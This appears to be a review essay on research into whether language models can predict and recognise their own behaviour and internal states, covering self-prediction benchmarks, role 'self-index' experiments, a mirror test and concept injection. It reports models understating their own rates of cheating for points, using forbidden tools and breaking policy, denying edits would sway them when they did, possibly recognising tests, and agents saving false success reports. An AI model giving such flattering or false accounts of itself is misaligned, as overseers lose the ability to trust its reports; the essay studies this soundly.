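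Equal scores for the two questions don't prove that the models used no information about themselves. A model might answer a question about AI agents in general by working through the item itself and assuming that others would do the same. Such a model has some information about itself but doesn't distinguish itself from other models. There is some weak evidence for this. When six of the models predicted how other named models would do on factual questions, their predictions fitted their own results better (0.28) than the named model's results (0.21). The evidence is weak because it comes from the data used to choose the prompts. In those data, the models also had a clear advantage in predicting their own factual knowledge, but that advantage almost disappeared in the final test.

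### How much is there to know?

A low correlation could mean that a model lacks self-knowledge or that the measured rates are unreliable. In the sycophancy evaluation, each rate comes from at most 20 questions. If a model's true rate is 30 per cent, the rate measured on 20 questions will typically be off by about 10 percentage points. Even predictions that matched every true rate would not correlate perfectly with such measurements.

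The *noise ceiling*, *c*, is the correlation that this perfect predictor would achieve. Blandfort and Pawar estimated it by simulating pairs of repeated measurements and taking the square root of their correlation. If the repeats correlate at 0.81, the ceiling is 0.9. The researchers dropped any combination of model and evaluation with a ceiling below about 0.71. For the rest, the median ratio of correlation to ceiling was 0.27 when the models predicted their own behaviour from the exact items, so noise was not the main reason for their low scores.

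It is also possible that a model has little to know about itself because all the models behave alike. Let *r* be the correlation between a model's rates and the average rates of the other models. Dividing by the ceiling corrects for noise, and squaring the result gives the share of the model's reliable variation that it has in common with the others. The model-specific share is the remainder:

share = 1 − (*r*/*c*)²

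With *r* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.9, *r*/*c* is about 0.67, its square is 0.44, and the model-specific share is 0.56. Without the correction, the share would be 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, which would count some of the noise as model-specific.

The share was about 0.04 for factual knowledge, because the models mostly did badly on the same subjects. Even a model that predicted its own performance perfectly would have almost no advantage there over someone who knew how the other models performed. The share was about 0.97 for breaking airline policy, but that evaluation is a weak test because it had only seven test conditions and the models saw only the start of each case.

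The evaluation of demographic bias, which measures how an applicant's age, sex and race affect decisions such as whether to grant a loan, may be the best test of self-knowledge, because the model-specific share was 0.76, the models could see all the relevant material, and there were 33 test conditions. Even so, the correlation was 0.26 whether the questions were about the model itself or about AI agents in general. Five of the twelve entries were excluded because their rates were too noisy. The models' predictions from the exact items also added a little to what the other models' behaviour already showed (a partial correlation of 0.15). This could reflect some self-knowledge, or the models may just have picked up something useful from the items.

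### Reading one's own record

An agent with persistent memory could look up what it had done before. In the second row of the table, the model received its own measured rates in some conditions and predicted the rest. This raised the correlation from 0.04 to 0.19, but a different model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 with the same record.

The analyst made better predictions, but it may not have learned more from the records. In a separate comparison, the records improved its predictions by 0.08, while the models' predictions about themselves improved by 0.13. The analyst seems to have started with a better idea of how AI models behave. However, the 0.13 figure is probably too high because it leaves out cases where a model's original prediction was the same for every condition.

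Blandfort and Pawar had six models each read the records of all six, to separate self-knowledge from skill at reading records. The correlation averaged 0.24 when a model read its own record and 0.25 when it read another model's. Telling the models whose record they were reading made no difference.

Storing the coding agent's logs in its memory may well make it better at predicting whether it will skip a slow test suite. But the engineer could expect another model to predict this at least as well from the same logs. The records in this experiment were accurate measurements, whereas an agent that writes its own records may save false reports of success.

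### A bias in the model's favour

Asking a model about itself rather than about AI agents in general changed its predictions, mostly in its favour. In the six evaluations where a high rate meant harmful behaviour, models given only a description of the situation predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When they saw the exact items, the gap was 9 points. In the evaluation of factual knowledge, where a high rate is good, their predictions were higher for themselves, by 7 points with the description and 2 points with the exact items.

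The wording of the question may explain part of this. In a further test, smaller models answered exactly zero 72 per cent of the time when the question was about "you", compared with 49 per cent when the same question was about AI agents in general. A model asked how often it would misuse a tool may answer with a rule, "I would not", instead of a forecast. Describing the measurement in more detail sometimes made the problem worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted that it would choose wrong answers for extra points 75 per cent of the time, but its prediction fell to zero when the prompt spelled out what counted as cheating.

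A lower estimate can be more accurate. For cheating, the models' predictions about themselves from a description were only 2 points too low on average, while those about AI agents in general were 31 points too high. In most of the other harmful categories, the models underestimated their own behaviour by more, including by 42 points for the use of forbidden tools. An engineer should therefore not take a model's answer of "I would not" as reassurance. Blandfort and Pawar recommend showing the model the actual test items and asking about AI agents in general, or measuring the behaviour of a similar model.

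Larger models were not clearly better at predicting their own behaviour. In four evaluations, the correlation for direct reports was 0.02 higher for the frontier models than for the smaller ones. The confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is possible.

### Training a model on its own behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models to predict their own answers to questions about particular kinds of behaviour. Each model predicted how much more often it would endorse a behaviour when this meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". This difference varies a lot between models, so general knowledge of AI helps little in predicting it. On new categories of behaviour, fine-tuning raised the correlation between a model's predictions and its actual results from 0.46 to 0.93 for Llama and from −0.17 to 0.72 for DeepSeek.

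But training also changed the behaviour that the models were predicting. The fine-tuned Llama, whose behaviour changed most, made predictions that matched its new behaviour (0.93) better than its old behaviour (0.74). These figures don't quite support Blandfort and Pawar's claim that it partly describes the model it used to be. The claim fits Qwen better, since its predictions matched its old behaviour (0.95) better than its new behaviour (0.85). Experimenters therefore have to measure the behaviour again after training. In the evaluation of demographic bias, all four models' direct reports improved, even after Blandfort and Pawar allowed for changes in how closely each model's behaviour resembled that of other models. Direct reports didn't improve consistently for sycophancy or factual knowledge.

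They then tried training similar to that of Binder and colleagues, using 30,000 examples in which the model predicts a property of its answer to a single prompt. The table shows the percentage of answers to new prompts that the models predicted correctly, and how well their direct reports correlated with their tendencies.

| Model | Single answers, before | Single answers, after | Tendencies, before | Tendencies, after |
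|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8 | 73.6 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2 | 70.2 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9 | 64.7 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2 | 71.4 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The models became much better at predicting single answers but hardly improved on tendencies, so the two studies can both be right. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that when a model reads a prompt, its activations already contain information about the answer, and training teaches it to report that information. A tendency across many situations may not be represented in any single pass through the network, in which case the model could only memorise facts about it. They have not tested this explanation. The most direct test would be to look in a model's activations for information about how often it behaves in a given way, but they also propose tests that use only its answers.

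### Will this edit change your answer?

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) presents a benchmark that again uses single prompts but covers a wider range of questions. The paper's definition of self-modelling, like the one used here, doesn't require privileged access.

The benchmark has nine types of task, based on problems in mathematics, coding, safety and social bias. In three of them, the model has to say whether a proposed edit to a prompt would change its answer, how likely a change is, or which of three edits is most likely to cause one. In a fourth, the model writes such an edit itself, and in a fifth it identifies the part of a prompt that most affects its answer. In three more, it predicts its full output, how often its output will have some feature (such as a loop in a piece of code), or its chance of being right. In the last, it recalls how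 confident it was in an earlier answer. Zeng and colleagues compare each response with what the same model actually does.

Raw scores can be misleading because a model whose answer changes after only 5 per cent of edits can score 0.95 by always predicting no change. The *skill score* corrects for this by subtracting the score of a dummy predictor that uses only how often each outcome occurs. A model that scores 0.90 on this task therefore has a skill score of −0.05. DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of 18 models, had an average skill score of 0.147 across all nine tasks, where 1 is the maximum.

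In one example, the model has to add the weights of Grace, who weighs 125 pounds, and Alex, who weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much. The correct answer is 623. The edited version adds a note that the dataset records Alex's weight as 497 pounds, although the problem implies 498. With this note, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all ten. Yet when asked whether the note would change their answer, both models replied that they would ignore it and rely on the stated relationship.

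Claude Opus 4.7 made the same prediction, which was scored correct because the model changed its answer in only three of ten trials. All three models gave sensible reasons for ignoring the note, but those reasons described what a careful solver should do, which doesn't show what GPT-5.5 or Gemini will do. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, "I would not" was also often a poor forecast.

### What reinforcement learning improved

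Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three open models on a mixture of these tasks and examples from about 100 other datasets. The reward was the task score plus a bonus for answering in the required format. All three models improved (see the first two columns of figures).

| Model | Skill, all nine tasks, before | After | Skill, seven tasks, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
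| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.007 | 0.092 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.108 | 0.120 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.080 | 0.127 | −0.03 | 0.00 |

The last two columns average Zeng and colleagues' results without two tasks: predicting the full output and writing an edit that changes the answer. The dummy predictor scores zero on the two excluded tasks, so any success counts as skill, though it may require little self-knowledge. In one training example, the model changed a question about a society's first annual exhibition to ask about its second, which would change almost any model's answer. On the other seven tasks, the trained models were on average no better than the dummy predictor, although all three had some skill at picking the most disruptive of three edits.

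Part of the gain also came from better formatting, because the benchmark gives unreadable answers the worst possible score. Zeng and colleagues estimate that better predictions account for 88 per cent of Qwen's improvement in raw score, but 45 per cent of Llama's and 38 per cent of GPT-OSS's.

They also had the trained models predict each other's behaviour, as Binder and colleagues did, and found no consistent advantage for models predicting themselves. Qwen could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could. The exception was Qwen and GPT-OSS after both had trained on estimating how often an edit changes an answer. Each then predicted itself better than the other model did. Qwen's skill was 0.129 on itself, compared with 0.067 for GPT-OSS on Qwen, and GPT-OSS scored 0.125 on itself, compared with 0.085 for Qwen on GPT-OSS. This exception deserves some weight because these two models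 had similar skill before training, while Llama started far behind. A model could have a real advantage in predicting itself that is too small to show when the other model is much better at the task.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers further evidence for an own-model advantage. Models explained their answers, and other models used the explanations to predict how the first models would behave. A model's own explanation helped more than an explanation from a model of a different family that had given the same answer, even when that model was stronger. The paper interprets this as privileged self-knowledge. But an explanation is also a sample of how a model reasons, so it could help predict the model's next answer even if the model had not introspected.

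### What a test on agents would need

Most of these experiments test predictions about a single reply. In the four agentic evaluations in *Strangers to Themselves*, the models had to predict what would happen from the opening state alone, without much of the information an agent would have. A poor prediction could therefore reflect the difficulty of forecasting a long interaction as well as a lack of self-knowledge. Some models never misbehaved in these evaluations, so there were no differences between conditions to predict. Blandfort and Pawar cannot tell whether these models normally behave this way or had recognised that they were being tested.

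Neither Blandfort and Pawar nor Zeng and colleagues gave the models a working memory or a monitor. Blandfort and Pawar came closest by putting measured rates in the prompt, but they chose and checked those rates themselves. A working agent would have to decide for itself what to record, find it again, and notice when a new model or profile had made it out of date.

To test such an agent, the engineer could ask it before each session whether it would get permission to block orders, and ask a second model with access to the same logs and monitor reports the same question. If the agent's forecasts were consistently more accurate than the second model's, that would be evidence that the agent had information about itself that was not in the files. The engineer would have to keep the forecasts out of the agent's memory so that they could not influence its behaviour.

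## Whether models recognise their own messages and internal states

Suppose the engineer asks the coding agent whether it has already tried raising the time limit. To answer, the agent only has to tell its own messages from those of the engineer and the tools. This requires no prediction, so a model that predicts its own behaviour badly might still do it well. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this ability on 25 open-weight models. They did not address subjective experience, for which they say no accepted test exists.

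### The same text in three roles

Li and colleagues wrote 150 short, neutral texts without the words "I" or "you". They placed each text in three conversations, once as an assistant message, once as a user message and once as a system message. They formatted the conversations with each model's own chat template, the fixed format that labels messages with their roles. The wording was identical, so any difference in how the model processed the text had to come from the label or the formatting around it.

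At every layer, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers. Let *D*ᴬᵁ be the distance between the representations of the assistant and user versions of a text, and define *D*ᴬˢ and *D*ᵁˢ in the same way for the other pairs. The main measure is:

*R*ᴬ = *D*ᵁˢ / [(*D*ᴬᵁ + *D*ᴬˢ)/2]

If the user and system versions are 1 unit apart and the assistant version is 4 units from both, *R*ᴬ is 0.25. A layer carries the self-index if, in at least 80 per cent of the 75 texts kept for testing, *R*ᴬ is smaller than the matching ratios for the other two roles, meaning that the user and system versions are closer to each other than either is to the assistant version. A model counts as having a self-index if any layer after the first third of the network meets this standard, and 13 of the 25 models qualified.

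The standard is rather lenient, since one version usually stands apart from the other two and a model has to meet the standard at only one layer. The models' next-token predictions give some independent support. In models that could also recognise their own messages, the predictions for the assistant version typically differed from those for the other two versions about five times as much as those two differed from each other. The ratio was 1.3 in models that had the index but could not recognise their messages, and 0.46 in models with neither.

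To test recognition, the researchers asked each model whether "you", the user or the system had written the message. Qwen3.8-27B gave "you" a probability of 77 per cent for assistant messages and at most 7 per cent for the others. Seven of the 25 models passed this test, and all seven were among the 13 that had a self-index. If the two properties were unrelated, the chance of this would be C(13,7)/C(25,7), or 0.004. This calculation treats the models as independent, but the seven include two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family and two versions of Qwen3.8.

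"Recognise" also overstates some of the results. A model passed if it answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for assistant messages than for the others. In the items used for the next experiment, EXAONE-4.0.1-32B answered "you" for 24 per cent of assistant messages and 5 per cent of user messages.

### Removing and installing the mark

Li and colleagues then edited the models' activations to see whether recognition depends on the index. At each layer, they found the eight directions along which the assistant and user versions of a text differ most. If *x* is the representation to be edited, *y* is the representation of the same text in the other role, and the columns of *B* are the eight directions, the edit is:

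*x* ← *x* + (*yB* − *xB*)*B*ᵀ

This replaces only the values along those directions. *Removal* gives an assistant message the values of a user message, and *installation* does the reverse.

The researchers edited six models, one of them both with and without written reasoning. Removal reduced the rate of "you" to 7 per cent or less in all seven cases. Installation was less consistent. It raised Qwen3.8-27B's rate for user messages from 4 to about 53 per cent when the model answered without reasoning, but closed only 9 per cent of the gap in GLM-5.3-Flash. Editing eight random directions changed the rate by at most 15 percentage points. The models could still report the last number in the message and multiply two numbers, so the edits had not simply damaged them.

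This result was partly expected, because the researchers chose the directions for how well they separate assistant messages from user messages. The same edits also affected a task that never mentions authorship, which is more informative. The task is a game in which a setter thinks of a secret number and a guesser tries to find it. In one message, the writer says they are the setter. The model should reply "Go ahead" if that message has the assistant role and make a guess if it has the user role.

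With one version of the rules, installation increased how often gpt-oss-20b acted as the setter by 72 percentage points in games where the user had claimed that part. Removal made gpt-oss-120b give up the part in every game. Across the games that the unedited models could play properly, 13 of 18 edits changed the model's role as predicted, five had no effect, and none had the opposite effect. Removal never changed how Qwen3.8-27B played without reasoning, although it stopped the model from claiming the message when asked. The edits leave the role label in place, so the model may have had another way to work out its part.

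### An assigned role, not authorship

None of the models had written any of these texts, so a model that answered "you" was right about the label but wrong about who composed the words. Li and colleagues defend the design by arguing that a deployed model's context is its record of what it wrote, so it can rely only on the assigned role. That is reasonable for an ordinary conversation, but the self-index still marks role rather than authorship. The experiments concern the self-index and are not evidence of privileged access, since anybody who could read the labels would answer every question correctly.

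For some models, the mark depends heavily on formatting. Qwen3.8-27B's template adds an empty reasoning block to assistant messages. When the researchers removed this block and the model answered without reasoning, its rate of "you" answers fell from 79 to 10 per cent. The index remained at only 9 of 64 layers, all in the first fifth of the network, so by the study's standard the model no longer had one. With reasoning switched on, the model still identified 63 per cent of its messages as its own.

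Li and colleagues reply that installation makes models claim user messages as their own, even though those messages have no such block. They also say that two other models, phi-4 and Granite-4.1-30B, carry the index without any extra formatting, but neither is among the seven that recognise their messages. Installation does show that the formatting works through an internal state that later layers read, but not that this state tracks anything more than the formatting.

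### Notes that return from memory

When the coding agent reads Monday's note on Tuesday, the harness usually supplies it as a tool result or as part of the system message, not as an assistant message. In the models with a self-index, the same text lacked the mark when it appeared in a system message. An agent may therefore process its own notes as if someone else had written them.

This is an inference. Li and colleagues did not test tool messages or recalled notes, and they name agents as the natural next case. Their texts also avoided the first person, whereas a note that begins "I raised the time limit" gives the model a clue about its author. The model could attribute such a note correctly from its wording, without any internal mark.

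If nothing marked a note as the agent's own, the agent might mistake its earlier guess for independent evidence, as can already happen when a summary drops its sources. But it might also check the note more strictly, since Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models judge the same action more favourably in an assistant message than in a user message.

Two experiments come close to testing this, though neither measures the index. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested six models on a series of word pairs. For some pairs the model was given both words and repeated the second, and for others it made up the second word. When asked immediately, the models identified all their own words. When asked after the whole series, they correctly attributed only 38 per cent of their own words, compared with 76 per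 cent of the words they had been given.

Those two figures average 57 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing, so they mostly reflect a habit of answering that a word came from outside. Feedback after each answer evened out the two rates but left the average at 57 per cent. The task also differs from recalling a note because the models repeated the supplied words in their replies. Both kinds of word therefore appeared in assistant messages, so the models could not have used a mark on those messages to tell them apart.

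The other experiment used Qwen3.8-27B, one of the seven models that recognise their own messages, as a coding agent. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, restarted one session many times from a point where the agent had chosen a solution but had not yet built it. The agent kept to its plan in all 15 runs with the full history, and in 13 of 35 runs where the harness replaced the history with a summary written by the model. In most of the runs that changed course, the agent came to believe, wrongly, that the original plan was impossible.

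Woolford and Suzuki's own method keeps all the agent's visible messages word for word and tells the agent to treat the retained statements as earlier claims. The agent kept to its plan in 24 of 35 runs with this guidance and 20 of 35 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Since the methods also keep different amounts of information, the results can't show whether the agent failed to recognise any text as its own.

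A direct test would put the same notes in assistant, tool and system messages, measure the index, and ask the agent to identify each note's author. It should include some notes written by the agent and others written by an engineer, with and without source labels like those the harness adds in *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026).

### A mirror test for agents that can see

An agent can also learn about itself from what it sees. *MIRROR on the Wall* (Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to Wang's MIRROR benchmark, put agents in a simulated room with a mirror and several coloured cubes. The agent could not see its own body directly, so it had to work out its colour from its reflection and go to the matching cube.

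In other versions of the task, the researchers removed the mirror, told the agent the wrong colour, or added up to six other agents. In a final version, objects partly hid the reflection, and the agent only had to name its colour. The table shows success rates in per cent. The last column gives the share of runs in the basic task where the agent named a colour for itself before the mirror came into view.

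| Model | Mirror | No mirror | Told wrong colour | Other agents | Partly hidden | Named a colour too early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 52 | 14 | 67 | 48 | 62 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 71 | 14 | 43 | 67 | 14 | 57 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 57 | 10 | 29 | 19 | 5 | 19 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57 | 5 | 33 | 38 | 10 | 14 |
| GPT 5.1 | 52 | 19 | 52 | 38 | 24 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43 | 10 | 33 | 38 | 19 | 43 |
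| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 38 | 38 | 71 | 19 | 24 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 10 | 0 | 24 | 33 | 0 | 24 |

Claude has the highest score with a mirror, but it also found the right cube in about half of the runs without one, when it could not see its own colour. Ziliotto and colleagues attribute such successes to guessing or shortcuts. The mirror added 38 percentage points for Claude, compared with 57 for Qwen and only 5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the rates are multiples of 1/21, which suggests about 21 runs per cell, so small differences mean little.

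The researchers also recorded whether the mirror was in view before the agent's final decision. For Ministral it was in 86 per cent of the basic runs, but the agent chose the right cube in only 10 per cent. Having the mirror in view was clearly not enough, though this measure doesn't show whether the agent used it. Without a mirror, Claude named a colour for itself in every run, while GPT 5.1 did so in 38 per cent.

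Claude's success rate fell from 90 to 14 per cent when it was told the wrong colour, although the mirror was in view in every run. The stored self-description apparently overrode what the agent could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed differently, naming its true colour at some point in 95 per cent of these runs but going to the matching cube in only 33 per cent.

The version with other agents is harder to interpret, because some of them could have the same colour as the agent being tested. An agent that mistook another's reflection for its own might still choose the right cube.

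Apart from the runs with a false description, the mirror test comes closest to self-modelling, though it concerns the agent's body rather than its behaviour. It does not test privileged access, because anyone watching the same video could learn the agent's colour.

### Injecting a concept

To test for privileged access, an experimenter needs a fact about the model's internal state that isn't in the transcript. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, creates such a fact by altering the model's activations. Lindsey recorded a model's activations for the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. This gives a list of numbers, *v*, that stands for the concept of bread. Lindsey then added it to the activations *h* at one layer during an unrelated conversation, with a strength α:

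*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

The prompt explained that researchers could inject thoughts and asked the model whether it noticed one. To succeed, the model had to report an injection before mentioning the concept, and then name the concept correctly. Without the first requirement, the model could infer the answer from its own output, for example after writing about bread.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. None of the standard Claude models reported an injection in 100 trials without one, so their false-alarm rates are probably below about 3 per cent. The same injections did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no". In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the reply denied that there was any injected thought and then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

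Lindsey requires an introspective report to be accurate and to depend on the state it describes in a way that does not pass through the model's own output. The model must also represent that it is in that state, rather than just put the state into words. Lindsey did not directly show that models meet this last condition. Vivid details in the replies, such as the claim that a thought felt "overly intense", may well be invented.

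In another experiment, Lindsey set the model's reply to a random word, such as "bread", and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called it an accident. But if Lindsey had injected the concept of bread before the reply, Opus 4.1 more often said it had meant the word and made up a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the reply had no such effect.

This result goes beyond the self-index experiments. The model disowned the forced word even though it appeared in an assistant message, so some models must use more than the role label to recognise their own messages. Someone reading the transcript could also see that "bread" was out of place, but could not see the earlier injection that changed the model's answer.

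### Replications and the circuit behind them

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reproduced the detection result in two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B, using several prompts, with no false alarms on the standard ones. The ability appears to come from a particular stage of training. Before that stage, Gemma claimed to detect an injection in about 40 per cent of trials, whether or not there was one. Another model, OLMo, did not gain the ability from training to imitate good answers, but did after it was trained on pairs of better and worse answers.

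The same study traced part of the mechanism. Some internal features respond to unusual changes in the activations and suppress other features that would make the model answer "no". Disabling the activation direction associated with refusing requests raised Gemma's detection rate from 11 to 64 per cent and its false alarm rate from zero to 7 per cent. The researchers suggest that models trained to deny having thoughts may under-report what they can detect.

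Naming the concept depends on largely different mechanisms in later layers. This fits the argument in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) that models can notice an anomaly without being able to identify it. A model may therefore correctly detect a change but misidentify it.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) switched the injection off before the model began to answer, so the injection could not directly influence the wording of the answer. Results from smaller models need more caution. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injections made Llama 3.1 8B more inclined to say "yes" to any question, including whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. This general shift toward "yes" accounted for all of the model's apparent ability to detect injections.

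### Can a report be caused by a state without describing it?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that concept injection tests something an observer could not learn from the prompt, but they doubt that the model's report is about its internal states. In Lindsey's trials, "my activations have been altered" was true exactly when "something is unusual" was true, so correct answers do not show which of the two the model detected.

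They therefore added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern with few false alarms on ordinary trials, often labelled these trials as injections too. That answer could have been reasonable when the only alternative was that nothing had happened, because such a prompt also changes the model's internal representations. But when the researchers added "manipulation of the text" as an option, the models still couldn't reliably distinguish it from injection. Claude might do better, but only Anthropic can run the test on Opus 4.1.

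Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models learn to predict labels derived from their own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input text predicted the labels as well as the models did, so success on those tasks is not evidence that models have privileged access to their internal states.

Their deeper objection would remain even if a model could distinguish every kind of interference. A short program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a number inside the network passed a threshold. Its reports would be accurate and caused by the internal state, but the program would not represent that state as its own. The circuit in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* responds to changes in many directions, not just to a single threshold, but it could still detect those changes without representing them as the model's own.

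The definition used here does not require such a representation, so concept injection is still the best evidence of at least a narrow and unreliable kind of privileged access. It is less clear how useful this is for monitoring an agent. If the coding agent reported that something seemed wrong with its processing, the engineer could not tell whether its activations had changed or it had just read a strange line in a log.
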